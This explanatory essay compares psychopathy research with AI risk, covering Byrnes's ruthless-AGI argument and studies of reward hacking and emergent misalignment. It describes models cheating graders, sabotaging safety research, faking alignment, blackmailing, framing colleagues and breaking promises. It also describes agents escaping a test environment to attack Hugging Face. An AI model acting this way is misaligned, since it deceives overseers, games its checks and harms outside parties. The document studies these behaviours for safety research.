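If psychopathic people had a strong drive for every kind of reward, they should enjoy kindness and affection at least as much as other people do. In *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) found that people with more psychopathic traits reported enjoying these less. They surveyed 505 people online about their psychopathic traits and how much they enjoyed different kinds of social contact. The table shows the correlations.

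| Source of enjoyment | Affective traits | Interpersonal traits | Impulsive lifestyle | Antisocial behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being cruel or using others | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Being kind and fair | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Frequent sex | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Socializing in groups | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Admiration | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Letting others take charge | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

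A general increase in the desire for reward can't explain these results, because people with psychopathic traits reported more enjoyment of some things and less of others. But the large correlations for cruelty may partly reflect overlap between the questionnaires. Someone who admits to being callous and manipulative on one questionnaire is likely to agree with "I enjoy embarrassing others" on the other.

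Foulkes and colleagues call this pattern "inverted" social reward, in which cruelty is enjoyable and kindness is not. Their correlations show only that people with more psychopathic traits enjoy kindness less than others do, not that they don't enjoy it at all. Scores from *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, a small brain-imaging study of healthy adults by Vanova, Aldridge‐Waddon and colleagues (2025), help illustrate the difference. The 19 people who completed the same questionnaire averaged 31.8 out of 35 for enjoyment of kindness and 7.8 for enjoyment of cruelty.

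If these averages and their spread held more widely, someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathic traits would be expected to score about 28.7 for kindness and 12.2 for cruelty, and so would still enjoy kindness much more than cruelty. This estimate is rough, because Vanova's volunteers were few and had no history of violence for gain. Enjoyment of kindness and enjoyment of cruelty correlated at only −0.56 in *Social Reward Questionnaire (SRQ)*, the study that introduced the questionnaire, so they are not simply opposite ends of one scale.

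Vanova and colleagues did not measure psychopathy, but their results suggest that a person can want money and still be kind. Participants who enjoyed kindness more had more activity in the left putamen, part of the striatum, while they waited for a social reward such as applause or a conversation. They also more often responded fast enough to win imaginary money (r = 0.48). The sample was small, so either result could be a chance finding.

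Foulkes and colleagues repeated their questionnaires with 110 men in London. All four groups of psychopathic traits were again linked to greater enjoyment of cruelty, but only the affective traits were significantly linked to lower enjoyment of kindness. The men also pressed a button to win points marked with either a pound sign or Facebook's thumbs-up symbol. No psychopathic trait predicted how fast they responded to either symbol. Men with stronger interpersonal traits responded somewhat faster to the thumbs-up than to the pound sign, which could mean that they especially value approval. But the points had no cash value, so the experiment was a weak test of desire for money.

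Enjoyment of cruelty begins early in some people and is not unique to psychopathy. *Social Reward Questionnaire—Adolescent Version and its association with callous–unemotional traits* found that 11- to 16-year-olds with callous-unemotional traits also enjoy cruelty more and kindness less. *Scenario-specific aberrations of social reward processing in dimensional schizotypy and psychopathy* also linked enjoyment of cruelty to some traits of schizotypy, such as unusual perceptions and disorganized thinking.

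It is unclear what makes cruelty enjoyable. Foulkes and colleagues suggest that the reward could be the victim's suffering itself or the feeling of power that comes with causing it. Concern for others could be intact if the reward is power, because the person may dislike the suffering he causes but accept it to get the power. A person who enjoys the suffering itself wants the victim to be worse off, so the harm counts in favor of the act in the choice rule.

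If people find power over others rewarding, a strong reward drive could lead to cruelty even in someone with normal concern. In the earlier example of petty harm, the act brings a reward of 1, carries no punishment and does 2 points of harm. Suppose it also brings half a point of enjoyment from having power over the victim. For a person with ordinary weights, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so he refrains. If he gives every reward 1.5 times as much weight, the total is 2.25 − 2 = +0.25, so he does it. This weakens the earlier prediction that a strong drive would rarely lead to petty harm.

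The usual money-for-shocks task can't detect whether someone enjoys hurting people, because the more harmful option always pays more. A person who chooses it may want the money, the receiver's pain or both. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to include choices in which the extra shocks bring the decider no money or cost them money. They could also vary whether the receiver knows that someone chose the shocks, to distinguish enjoyment of suffering from a desire for power. If the receiver thinks the shocks are accidental, a person who wants power should lose interest, but a person who enjoys suffering should not.

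### Does the answer depend on the trait?

The evidence that psychopathy involves weak concern for others is strongest for the affective-interpersonal traits. Meanness predicted lower generosity in the largest study. Among the dementia patients, those with more callous traits were less averse to harming others, and in both of Foulkes's samples, affective traits were linked to less enjoyment of kindness. A strong drive for reward might add to the harm such people do, but it isn't needed to explain their callousness.

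The strong form of the reward theory is more plausible for people who are mainly impulsive. Disinhibition did not predict lower generosity once Nero and colleagues controlled for meanness. In Foulkes's samples, people with an impulsive lifestyle reported the greatest enjoyment of frequent sex, and they enjoyed kindness modestly less in the first sample and not significantly less in the second. People who care about others but have a strong appetite for excitement would show roughly this pattern, though weak self-control would produce a similar one.

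Rule-breaking and violence are harder to classify. In Foulkes's online sample, antisocial behavior correlated with lower enjoyment of kindness about as strongly as affective traits did. The dementia patients who lied, stole or broke other rules without being aggressive were also less averse to harming others. Decety and colleagues found that higher Factor 2 scores correlated with a weaker insula response to another person's pain (r = −0.25) almost as strongly as higher Factor 1 scores did (r = −0.27). Because the factors overlap, some of the Factor 2 correlation may be due to callousness in men who are also impulsive.

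The scoring of the PCL-R limits how far the strong form of the reward hypersensitivity explanation can apply to people whom clinicians call psychopaths. Eight of the 20 items measure affective-interpersonal traits, so someone with none of these traits can score at most 24, well below the usual cut-off of 30. A person who cares normally about others but can't resist rewards may commit many crimes without meeting the usual criterion for psychopathy.

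## Would a brain-like AI be dangerous because of too strong a drive or missing social motives?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, expects an AI that learns like a human brain to be dangerous mainly because it would lack social motives. An unusually strong drive for reward might make such a system more dangerous, but an ordinary drive would be enough to make it lie and steal whenever doing so brought reward. The reward account of psychopathy suggests that an AI could also be dangerous if it cared about people but had so much to gain by harming them that its concern didn't stop it.

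Both arguments are about brain-like AGI, which is hypothetical. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could learn to do nearly anything a skilled person can. A brain-like AGI would learn and plan with the same kind of reward-driven algorithm as the human brain.

### A reward function with social terms

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behavior to get higher numbers. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function. Byrnes thinks the brain works roughly this way. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides it into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts almost blank and learns from experience. The steering subsystem contains circuits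 specified by genes, including the innate drives that make pain unpleasant and food rewarding to a hungry person. These drives act as the reward function, and according to *Social drives 1* there are dozens of them.

Suppose someone enjoys a meal at a new restaurant. Genes supply only the innate drive, which rewards eating when hungry. The learning subsystem then comes to value the restaurant, and a month later the person plans another visit, allowing for the holiday bus timetable and a closed road.

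Two of the drives Byrnes proposes are social. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant when a friend feels good and unpleasant when they suffer. Approval reward makes it pleasant when friends or people we admire think well of us, and unpleasant when they don't. Imagining their reaction can be enough, so people can feel proud or ashamed when nobody is watching. The reactions reverse toward an enemy, whose suffering can feel good. Byrnes attributes all of this to one hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Nobody has identified the cells that would track whether someone is a friend or an enemy.

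### What Byrnes thinks is different in sociopaths

Byrnes uses the word "sociopath" mainly for people with chronically low bodily arousal, who feel little sympathy or guilt. He thinks both social rewards are very weak in them, while most other drives, such as hunger, have their normal strength. His explanation is that arousal multiplies the social rewards but not the others. In simplified form:

total reward = non-social rewards + A × (sympathy reward + approval reward)

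where A is the person's arousal in response to other people. If A is 1 for an ordinary person and 0.2 for a sociopath, a friend's loss that counts 9 points against a theft for the first counts only 1.8 for the second. In the earlier example, where the theft brings a reward of 10 and an expected punishment of 3, the sociopath's total is 10 − 3 − 1.8 = +5.2, so he takes the money. His desire for it is entirely normal.

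Byrnes also uses this to explain why sociopaths readily appeal to other people's pity, which the psychologist Martha Stout regards as a warning sign. Most people dislike looking pathetic, but someone who doesn't mind what others think of him can use pity without that discomfort.

Byrnes offers the arousal theory as a simple idea that he likes, and the evidence on psychopathy supports it only partly. Arnett and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners did not have slower heart rates than other prisoners while pressing buttons for money, although a fast game may not reveal how strongly someone reacts to other people. Weak approval reward should also make admiration less enjoyable, yet Foulkes and colleagues found almost no correlation between psychopathic traits and enjoyment of admiration. Byrnes could reply that some sociopaths seek admiration for what it gets them, but Foulkes and colleagues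 asked people what they enjoy.

Some sociopaths may also have one unusually strong drive. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes proposes a separate "drive to feel feared" and notes that innate drives are much stronger in some people than in others. He thinks people seek prestige mainly because of approval reward and dominance mainly because of this other drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths and weak in others. A person with weak sympathy and a strong desire to be feared would have too little concern for others and too much drive for one particular reward. This is a narrower claim than general reward hypersensitivity.

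### Why ruthlessness would be the default

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He asks how an AI could run an innovative company for years, since random actions would almost never succeed. He thinks that in practice the AI must either imitate people who know what to do or have goals and search for actions that achieve them.

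A brain-like AGI would mostly search for whatever action scores best, by any available means, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do. If the goal is to make people happy, forcibly drugging them might score very well. If programmers punish lying, the system may learn only that getting caught is bad.

Suppose the system gains 5 points from a lie and loses 20 if the programmers discover it. When they discover half of its lies, a lie is worth 5 − 10 = −5 points on average, so the system tells the truth. If it becomes clever enough to hide 90% of them, a lie is worth 5 − 2 = +3, so it lies. Its desire for the 5 points hasn't changed, and the penalty was its only reason not to lie. This is why Byrnes doesn't need to assume a strong drive.

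People differ from such a system because evolution gave them social instincts. Byrnes thinks these instincts were useful partly because human planning is unreliable. A perfect planner could work out when kindness would win allies and be kind only then. People often fail to think that far ahead, so they do better if they want to be liked for its own sake. An AI that plans very well would not need this help, so its designers could leave out social rewards without making it less effective. Byrnes claims that preventing ruthlessness would take deliberate effort and that nobody yet knows how to do it, but he does not claim that intelligence always leads to ruthlessness.

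He excludes today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from this argument because he thinks they get almost all their abilities from imitating human writing, and most of the people they imitate are not ruthless. But he also thinks imitation can't take AI far beyond what people already know. Superintelligence would therefore require either a different kind of system or language models that rely much more on searching for what works, and he thinks both would be ruthless.

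This part of the argument is open to dispute. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, which makes it less certain where the models' abilities come from. The commenter also suggested that reinforcement learning might produce planners with human-like goals if it starts from a model that imitates people.

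Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of simulated years in a sealed box and have to develop new science. He thinks they would have to choose which new ideas to keep by whether those ideas help achieve their goals, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever they had learned from imitating people. But human societies have also developed science by keeping what works, and people still have social motives. The thought experiment shows why such models would have to pursue goals, but it doesn't show that they would lose their concern for others.

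### Poor punishment learning and optional perspective-taking

A December 2022 essay about psychopathic AI on the forum LessWrong offers a different diagnosis. Its author appears to be Cameron Berg, an AI researcher who studied cognitive science at Yale. The essay traces psychopathic behavior to two problems, neither of which is an excessive desire for reward.

One problem is that psychopathic people learn poorly from punishment. The essay relies on a 2004 passive avoidance experiment by Blair and colleagues, in which participants gained between 1 and 2,000 points for responding to four numbers and lost the same amounts for responding to four others. Non-psychopathic offenders made fewer mistakes when the possible loss was larger, but psychopathic offenders did not, although they learned normally from gains. The essay concludes that in psychopathy the approach system is normal, or perhaps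 hypersensitive, and the inhibition system is weak.

The other problem is that psychopathic people seem able to choose whether to take someone else's perspective. The essay cites the study by Drayton and colleagues, in which another person's view of a room interfered less with psychopathic prisoners' own answers. Most people automatically notice how their actions affect others, but a psychopathic person can notice these effects when that is useful and otherwise ignore them.

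One proposed remedy is that an AI should be able to learn from punishment as well as reward. Another is that it should predict how each possible action would affect other people, and its designers should make it impossible for the system to skip this step or leave the predictions out of its decisions.

These remedies would help less if the system didn't care about people. Predicting harm correctly puts the right value of H into the choice rule, but H affects the choice only if its weight, c, isn't zero. If c were zero, a system that always predicted its victims' distress would still steal from them, and it could use the predictions to manipulate them. The essay says the predictions should influence decisions, which implies a nonzero c, but it doesn't explain how to make the system give harm a negative value. Learning from punishment works only as long as someone can detect and punish what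 the system does.

A reply to the essay, apparently by Byrnes, objects to describing these differences as deficits. It suggests that psychopathic people might have ordinary drives at unusual strengths, just as someone can dislike scary films without having a broken part of the brain. Something most people would find very unpleasant might bother them only slightly. In Blair's experiment, they may have cared less about losing points, or enjoyed pressing the button more than they cared about their score. Other people may take someone's perspective automatically because they have found it rewarding thousands of times. Psychopathic people may never have formed that habit because they got nothing from it.

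An AI system could therefore have every ability the essay recommends and still be dangerous. It might learn quickly from punishment and understand people very well, yet give their suffering almost no weight. A test that checks only for missing abilities would not detect this problem.

The reply also suggests that psychopathic people may be cruel to relieve constant boredom, as well as because they have no reason not to be. The boredom explanation is close to the reward-deficiency hypothesis, in which ordinary pleasures have too little effect. An AI would have this problem only if its designers gave it something like boredom, for example through a reward function that strongly favors novelty.

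### What if an AI cares about people but has more to gain?

Approach dominance would apply to an AGI that has social motives but usually acts against them because other rewards outweigh them. This is an inference from the theory about people, and neither Byrnes nor the LessWrong essay argues that it is the main danger. Byrnes's account of the brain does allow for it, though. He describes a prisoner under torture who wants the pain to stop but also wants his friends' respect. Whether he gives up their secret depends on which motive is stronger.

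Slavery and genocide give some reason to take the idea seriously, because they required the cooperation of many people who were not psychopathic. False beliefs about the victims played a part, but so did self-interest, which can outweigh social motives of normal strength.

The argument is strongest when the AI becomes more capable. In the example of the friend's savings, the expected punishment and the harm add up to 12, so an ordinary person passes up a gain of 10. A highly capable system might find a way to gain 100. If the punishment and harm stay the same, the results are as follows.

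| Weights in the choice rule | Total for a gain of 10 | Total for a gain of 100 | Does harm if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (all weights 1) | −2 | +88 | 12 |
| Strong drive (a = 1.5) | +3 | +138 | 8 |
| Weak drive (a = 0.5) | −7 | +38 | 24 |
| Three times the usual concern (c = 3) | −20 | +70 | 30 |
| No concern (c = 0) | +7 | +97 | 3 |

Every system in the table does the harm when it can gain 100, even one that cares about others three times as much as an ordinary person does. A person's good behavior may therefore depend partly on having few chances to gain a great deal by hurting someone. This weakens the case for blaming an excessive drive, because the strength of the drive hardly matters once the possible gain is large enough. The problem arises because the system gives harm a fixed weight and can find a gain that outweighs it.

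However, a larger gain may also require more harm. Suppose the system gets its 100 points by emptying ten friends' accounts. The harm rises to 90, and if the expected punishment also rises tenfold, to 30, the total is 100 − 30 − 90 = −20. The system refrains, just as an ordinary person does with one account. But if it is clever enough to keep the expected punishment at 3, the total is 100 − 3 − 90 = +7, and it steals. In this example, concern for the victims would not prevent even one theft on its own, because the gain of 10 exceeds the harm of 9. Preventing the theft also requires fear of punishment, which a very capable system may have little reason to feel.

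A more capable system would also have better harmless options. If it can earn 95 points honestly and 100 by theft, theft gains it only 5 more points, fewer than the 12 points it loses by stealing. So the danger depends on how much more it can gain by doing harm than by taking its best harmless option. Greater ability could widen or narrow that gap, and the argument gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

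Social rewards might grow as well. A system that could help millions of people could earn a lot of gratitude by treating them well. In the example with fixed costs, this gratitude would have to be worth more than 88 points to stop the theft. But in Byrnes's model, approval has the most effect when it comes from someone important, with whom a lot is at stake. If a system no longer needs anything from people, their approval might come to matter less to it. If it still wants their approval, it might manipulate them to get it. Byrnes worries that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it.

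### Where the comparison with people breaks down

An AGI without social motives might not behave much like a psychopathic prisoner. Byrnes attributes sociopaths' laziness, impulsivity and thrill-seeking to low arousal, and there is no reason to expect low arousal in an AI. It could be patient, hardworking and careful to avoid punishment, so it might get a perfect score on tests based on card games or passive avoidance. It would most resemble a person with strong affective-interpersonal traits and no impulsive-antisocial ones.

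Giving an AI human social drives would not necessarily make it behave like a human. People grow up slowly, in human bodies, among others with similar power who can catch and shame them. Their sympathy may also depend on innate responses to faces, voices and touch. An AI that learned from different experiences might sympathize with teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with people. Byrnes notes that humans already disagree about whether flies deserve sympathy.

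An AI's drives are also easier to study than a person's. Psychologists have to infer human drives from behavior and brain scans, but programmers write an AI's reward function, so they can see whether it contains a social term and can change one term without changing the others. However, reading the reward function does not reveal everything the system has learned to want, as experiments on current models illustrate.

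### Lower the drive, strengthen social reward, or set a limit?

Weakening a drive that is too strong would not restrain a system that has no concern for others and expects no punishment, because any gain above zero would still be worth the harm. In a system with ordinary concern, the drive would have to fall to 0.12 of its usual strength before a gain of 100 no longer outweighed the 12 points against it. At that level the system would also stop doing useful work. An honest job that brings 10 points and takes 2 points of effort would be worth 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the system would not do it. Designers could reduce the weight on effort by the same proportion, but the system would then make the same choices as if they had raised the weights on harm and punishment instead.

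A more promising version reduces the attraction of very large gains. The philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed making AIs risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. Suppose a gain of x is worth

1 − e<sup>−x/10</sup>

A guaranteed payment of 10 is then worth 0.63, and a gain of 1,000 is worth almost exactly 1. The system would take the payment over a 50% chance of gaining 1,000, which is worth 0.5. But if a takeover were 99% certain to succeed, it would be worth 0.99, and people would have to offer about 46 to match that. Byrnes objects that the offer matters only while people control what the AI can get. A system that runs on many servers and earns its own money has little reason to want their payment.

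Strengthening social reward is closer to Byrnes's own research. His main worry about sympathy reward is that too much of it might make a system ruthless about making people happy, even keeping everyone on a heroin drip. Approval reward might prevent this, since people would object. Byrnes argues that sympathy reward would override everything else if it were very strong and have no effect if it were very weak, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without taking over. He admits he doesn't know what that strength is. It is also unclear whether a balance that works for today's opportunities would still work if the system could gain ten times as much.

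Byrnes hopes that approval reward would lead an AI to take pride in being honest, as some people do, so that it would dislike lying even if nobody could find out. Rewarding the AI for a particular person's approval probably wouldn't achieve this, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest and earns the same approval. He prefers to start with an AI that hates being confused and loves understanding things, which he thinks could grow into pride in telling the truth. He calls the plan convoluted and is unsure whether such pride would last if the AI became far more powerful than everyone around it.

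Setting a limit on harm deals most directly with the problem of scale. In the choice rule, harm is weighed against gain, so a large enough gain can always outweigh it. If the system instead rejects any plan that does serious harm and then chooses the best of the rest, a gain of 100 can't justify serious harm any more than a gain of 10 can. In earlier work, Byrnes suggested an AI that would regard manipulation as wrong even if nobody noticed and the victim benefited. If two of its rules conflicted, for example if it had to lie to protect someone from a murderer, it would do nothing and ask a person what to do.

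The main objection is that a limit works only as well as the system understands it. Training can punish only the harm that people detect, so a rule against harm may become a rule against detectable harm, just as the rule against lying did. The system might also find a strategy that the rule doesn't cover, such as gradually changing what people consider harmful.

Risk makes a strict limit hard to apply, even if the system understands the limit perfectly. Almost every useful action has some chance of hurting someone, so a ban on all risk would stop the system from doing almost anything useful. Suppose the designers instead allow any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. A plan with 100 steps, each carrying a risk of 0.9 in 10,000, would pass at every step but have a nearly 1% chance of seriously hurting someone. The designers could apply the limit to the whole plan, but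 they would have to decide where one plan ends and the next begins.

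## What do AI systems trained on reward show about strong pursuit and learned values?

Experiments on today's large language models can only partly test the argument about brain-like AGI, because these models learn human social norms from text before they are trained on task reward. An automatic grader provides the reward by scoring the model's attempts at tasks such as writing programs. A brain-like AGI would not start by imitating human writing, so these experiments can't test Byrnes's claim that it would be ruthless without built-in social motives. But they can show whether training on reward overrides or erodes the values a system has already learned, meaning the standards its behavior follows.

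### How cheating on coding tasks spread to other behavior

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), who reproduced the design at the UK AI Security Institute, describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic team told some models about certain hacks in their instructions and taught others about them earlier, using synthetic documents such as invented news articles and blog posts. It then trained the models on coding tasks from the company's own training that were open to those hacks.

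Training can turn a rare trick into a habit. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve, and one attempt ends the program before any test runs, which the grader counts as a pass. That attempt scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.125. Because the trick scored well above average, the training software makes it more likely. Once all eight attempts use the trick, they all score the same, so the software stops reinforcing it.

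After the Anthropic models learned to hack, they also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. The coding tasks rewarded passing tests, so a stronger pursuit of test scores doesn't obviously explain why a model would help a malicious user.

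The effect depended on how the instructions described the hack. The team used a method called inoculation prompting, adding a line to the training instructions that described hacking as acceptable and leaving it out of the later tests. The models still learned to hack, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that broader misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts was less dependable. It eliminated misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models carried out multi-step tasks as agents.

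If reward had become strong enough to outweigh everything else, permission to hack should have made little difference to how far the misbehavior spread. One explanation for why it mattered is that models learn from human writing that cheats tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Training a model to cheat would then make it behave more like an untrustworthy character, unless the instructions make cheating compatible with being a good assistant. Another is that permission removes the conflict between what the developer wants and what the grader rewards, so the model doesn't learn to put the grader first.

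### Do other models show the same effect?

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the spread from cheating to wider misalignment and the benefit of permission. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, so that it had to cheat to pass. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misalignment rose as the cheating began, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. Models trained on a version without the loopholes were also less misaligned than the models that cheated, so reward training alone was not enough to cause the misalignment.

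The researchers measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. One came from a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and another from a test in which it could frame a colleague to expand its own trading program. When the training instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case," the models cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

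Jose and Stastny then tried to teach this permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Its answers then favored hacking, even when challenged in a debate. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other models. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so p = 1/126, or 0.008.

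The documents had already made the model somewhat worse on the blackmail test before reward training, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. The model's stated opinion was a poor guide to how later training would change its behavior. The experiment used only one model. It also used far less text than the model's original training, so more extensive teaching might work better.

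Golechha and colleagues got weaker results with four open models from two families. When they described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most runs. Misconduct beyond the hacking was inconsistent. One small model, which had learned about the hacks from documents, framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but its average over six tests was only 12.8% because the other five averaged about 2%. GPT-OSS-120b, the largest model, changed little, and in one set of runs became better behaved.

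Golechha and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from giving permission, but they agreed, in response to a reader's question, that the low rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. In another experiment, GPT-OSS-120b and a second open model, Kimi K2.5, learned to cheat on a more varied set of coding tasks but showed almost no broader misconduct, so cheating can evidently become a habit without changing everything else about a model.

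Standard tests can also miss misconduct that appears only in certain settings. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and code with hidden security flaws. When the flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in a code-like format.

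Giving a model permission to misbehave during training can leave a similar hidden problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made this acceptable. When the same instruction appeared in later tests, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none when the instruction was absent or meant the opposite. This experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's result may be more robust. Still, good behavior in tests without the original instruction doesn't show that the misconduct is gone.

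### Following the grader or keeping a promise

The studies of cheating show how reward training can change a model's behavior, but they don't directly measure how strongly the model pursues reward. A model could repeat a trick that earned high scores without representing the grader at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether a model changes its behavior when it comes to believe that the grader rewards something different.

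The researchers trained copies of the same model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although using it would let the model complete its coding task. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

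| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

The change in beliefs roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version showed a similar pattern in a test that gave it a reason to falsify reports to a regulator. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty.

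These results raise a problem similar to the one with the choice rule. The gap could have widened because the grader's preference mattered more or because the leaders' preference mattered less. Tests of coding style help separate these possibilities. Højmark and colleagues gave the grader, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law opposing preferences about harmless details, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the grader's influence on the model grew relative to the law's, while the leaders' influence relative to the law's changed much less. This suggests that the model came to pursue the grader's approval more strongly, at least in matters of style.

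Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In GPT-OSS-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in a version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. These two models can cheat without much broader misconduct, so pursuit of the grader's approval can probably increase without a general loss of social values. But the o3 versions had no safety training, so they may behave differently from the models people use. The increase was also weaker in some of the coding tests.

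### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common reason in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI's technical report, quoted by Reece (2026), adds that the agents rarely gave up, even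 when a task appeared impossible. This behavior fits strong pursuit of a score, but the incident was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had reduced safeguards, and the outside investigators mainly examined one week of activity.

### Strong pursuit, shallow values or unrecognized limits?

Three explanations could account for this behavior. A model may pursue success so strongly that it overrides values that still influence it. Its values may be weak, or shallow, meaning they affect what it says but not what it does in unfamiliar situations. Or it may fail to recognize that an action is off limits. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish them.

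| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the studies contain |
|---|---|---|
| Strong pursuit | Behavior follows beliefs about what earns a high score | The late version of o3 broke or kept its promise largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded |
| Weak or shallow values | Misconduct that brings no reward, or stated values that don't guide behavior | GPT-4o gave harmful answers in a code-like format, and Llama's stated view of hacking didn't prevent the spread |
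| Poor recognition of limits | The model doesn't identify the act as forbidden, and a clear rule stops it | Models learned to hack despite instructions not to, and some agents hid their cheating |

Poor recognition has the least support. In one example, the late version of o3 described its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then carried it out. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way. A model might also recognize a rule but assume that breaking it has no real consequences because it is in a test. Researchers could check this by making clear in some trials that an action would affect people outside the test and seeing whether the model stops.

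The evidence for shallow values is strongest when a model misbehaves with nothing to gain. GPT-4o became misaligned by imitating flawed code, without any training on reward, so strong pursuit can't be the only cause of misbehavior. But in the study by Golechha and colleagues, the most misaligned models behaved much worse when they could benefit by framing a colleague than when they answered general questions. This fits the idea that a larger gain outweighs their values, although the tests also differed in length and format.

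Strong pursuit and shallow values may both contribute. Reward training can teach a model to do what the grader rewards, and if this requires cheating, the training may also weaken the model's other standards. The experiments that gave models permission to cheat suggest that a model can learn to do what the grader rewards without its other standards weakening.

None of these studies varied the sizes of the reward and the harm separately, which the money-for-shocks task does with people. Researchers could measure how many points a model gives up to spare a user a loss, and how many it gives up to avoid a loss of its own, such as part of a limited computing budget. Suppose it gives up 10 points in each case before reward training. If training makes points matter 1.5 times as much, both figures should fall to about 6.7. If training instead only reduces the weight on harm to the user, to 0.4 times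 what it was, the model should give up 4 points to spare the user and still give up 10 to spare itself. As with people, an equal fall in both figures could also mean that the model had become less sensitive to all losses.
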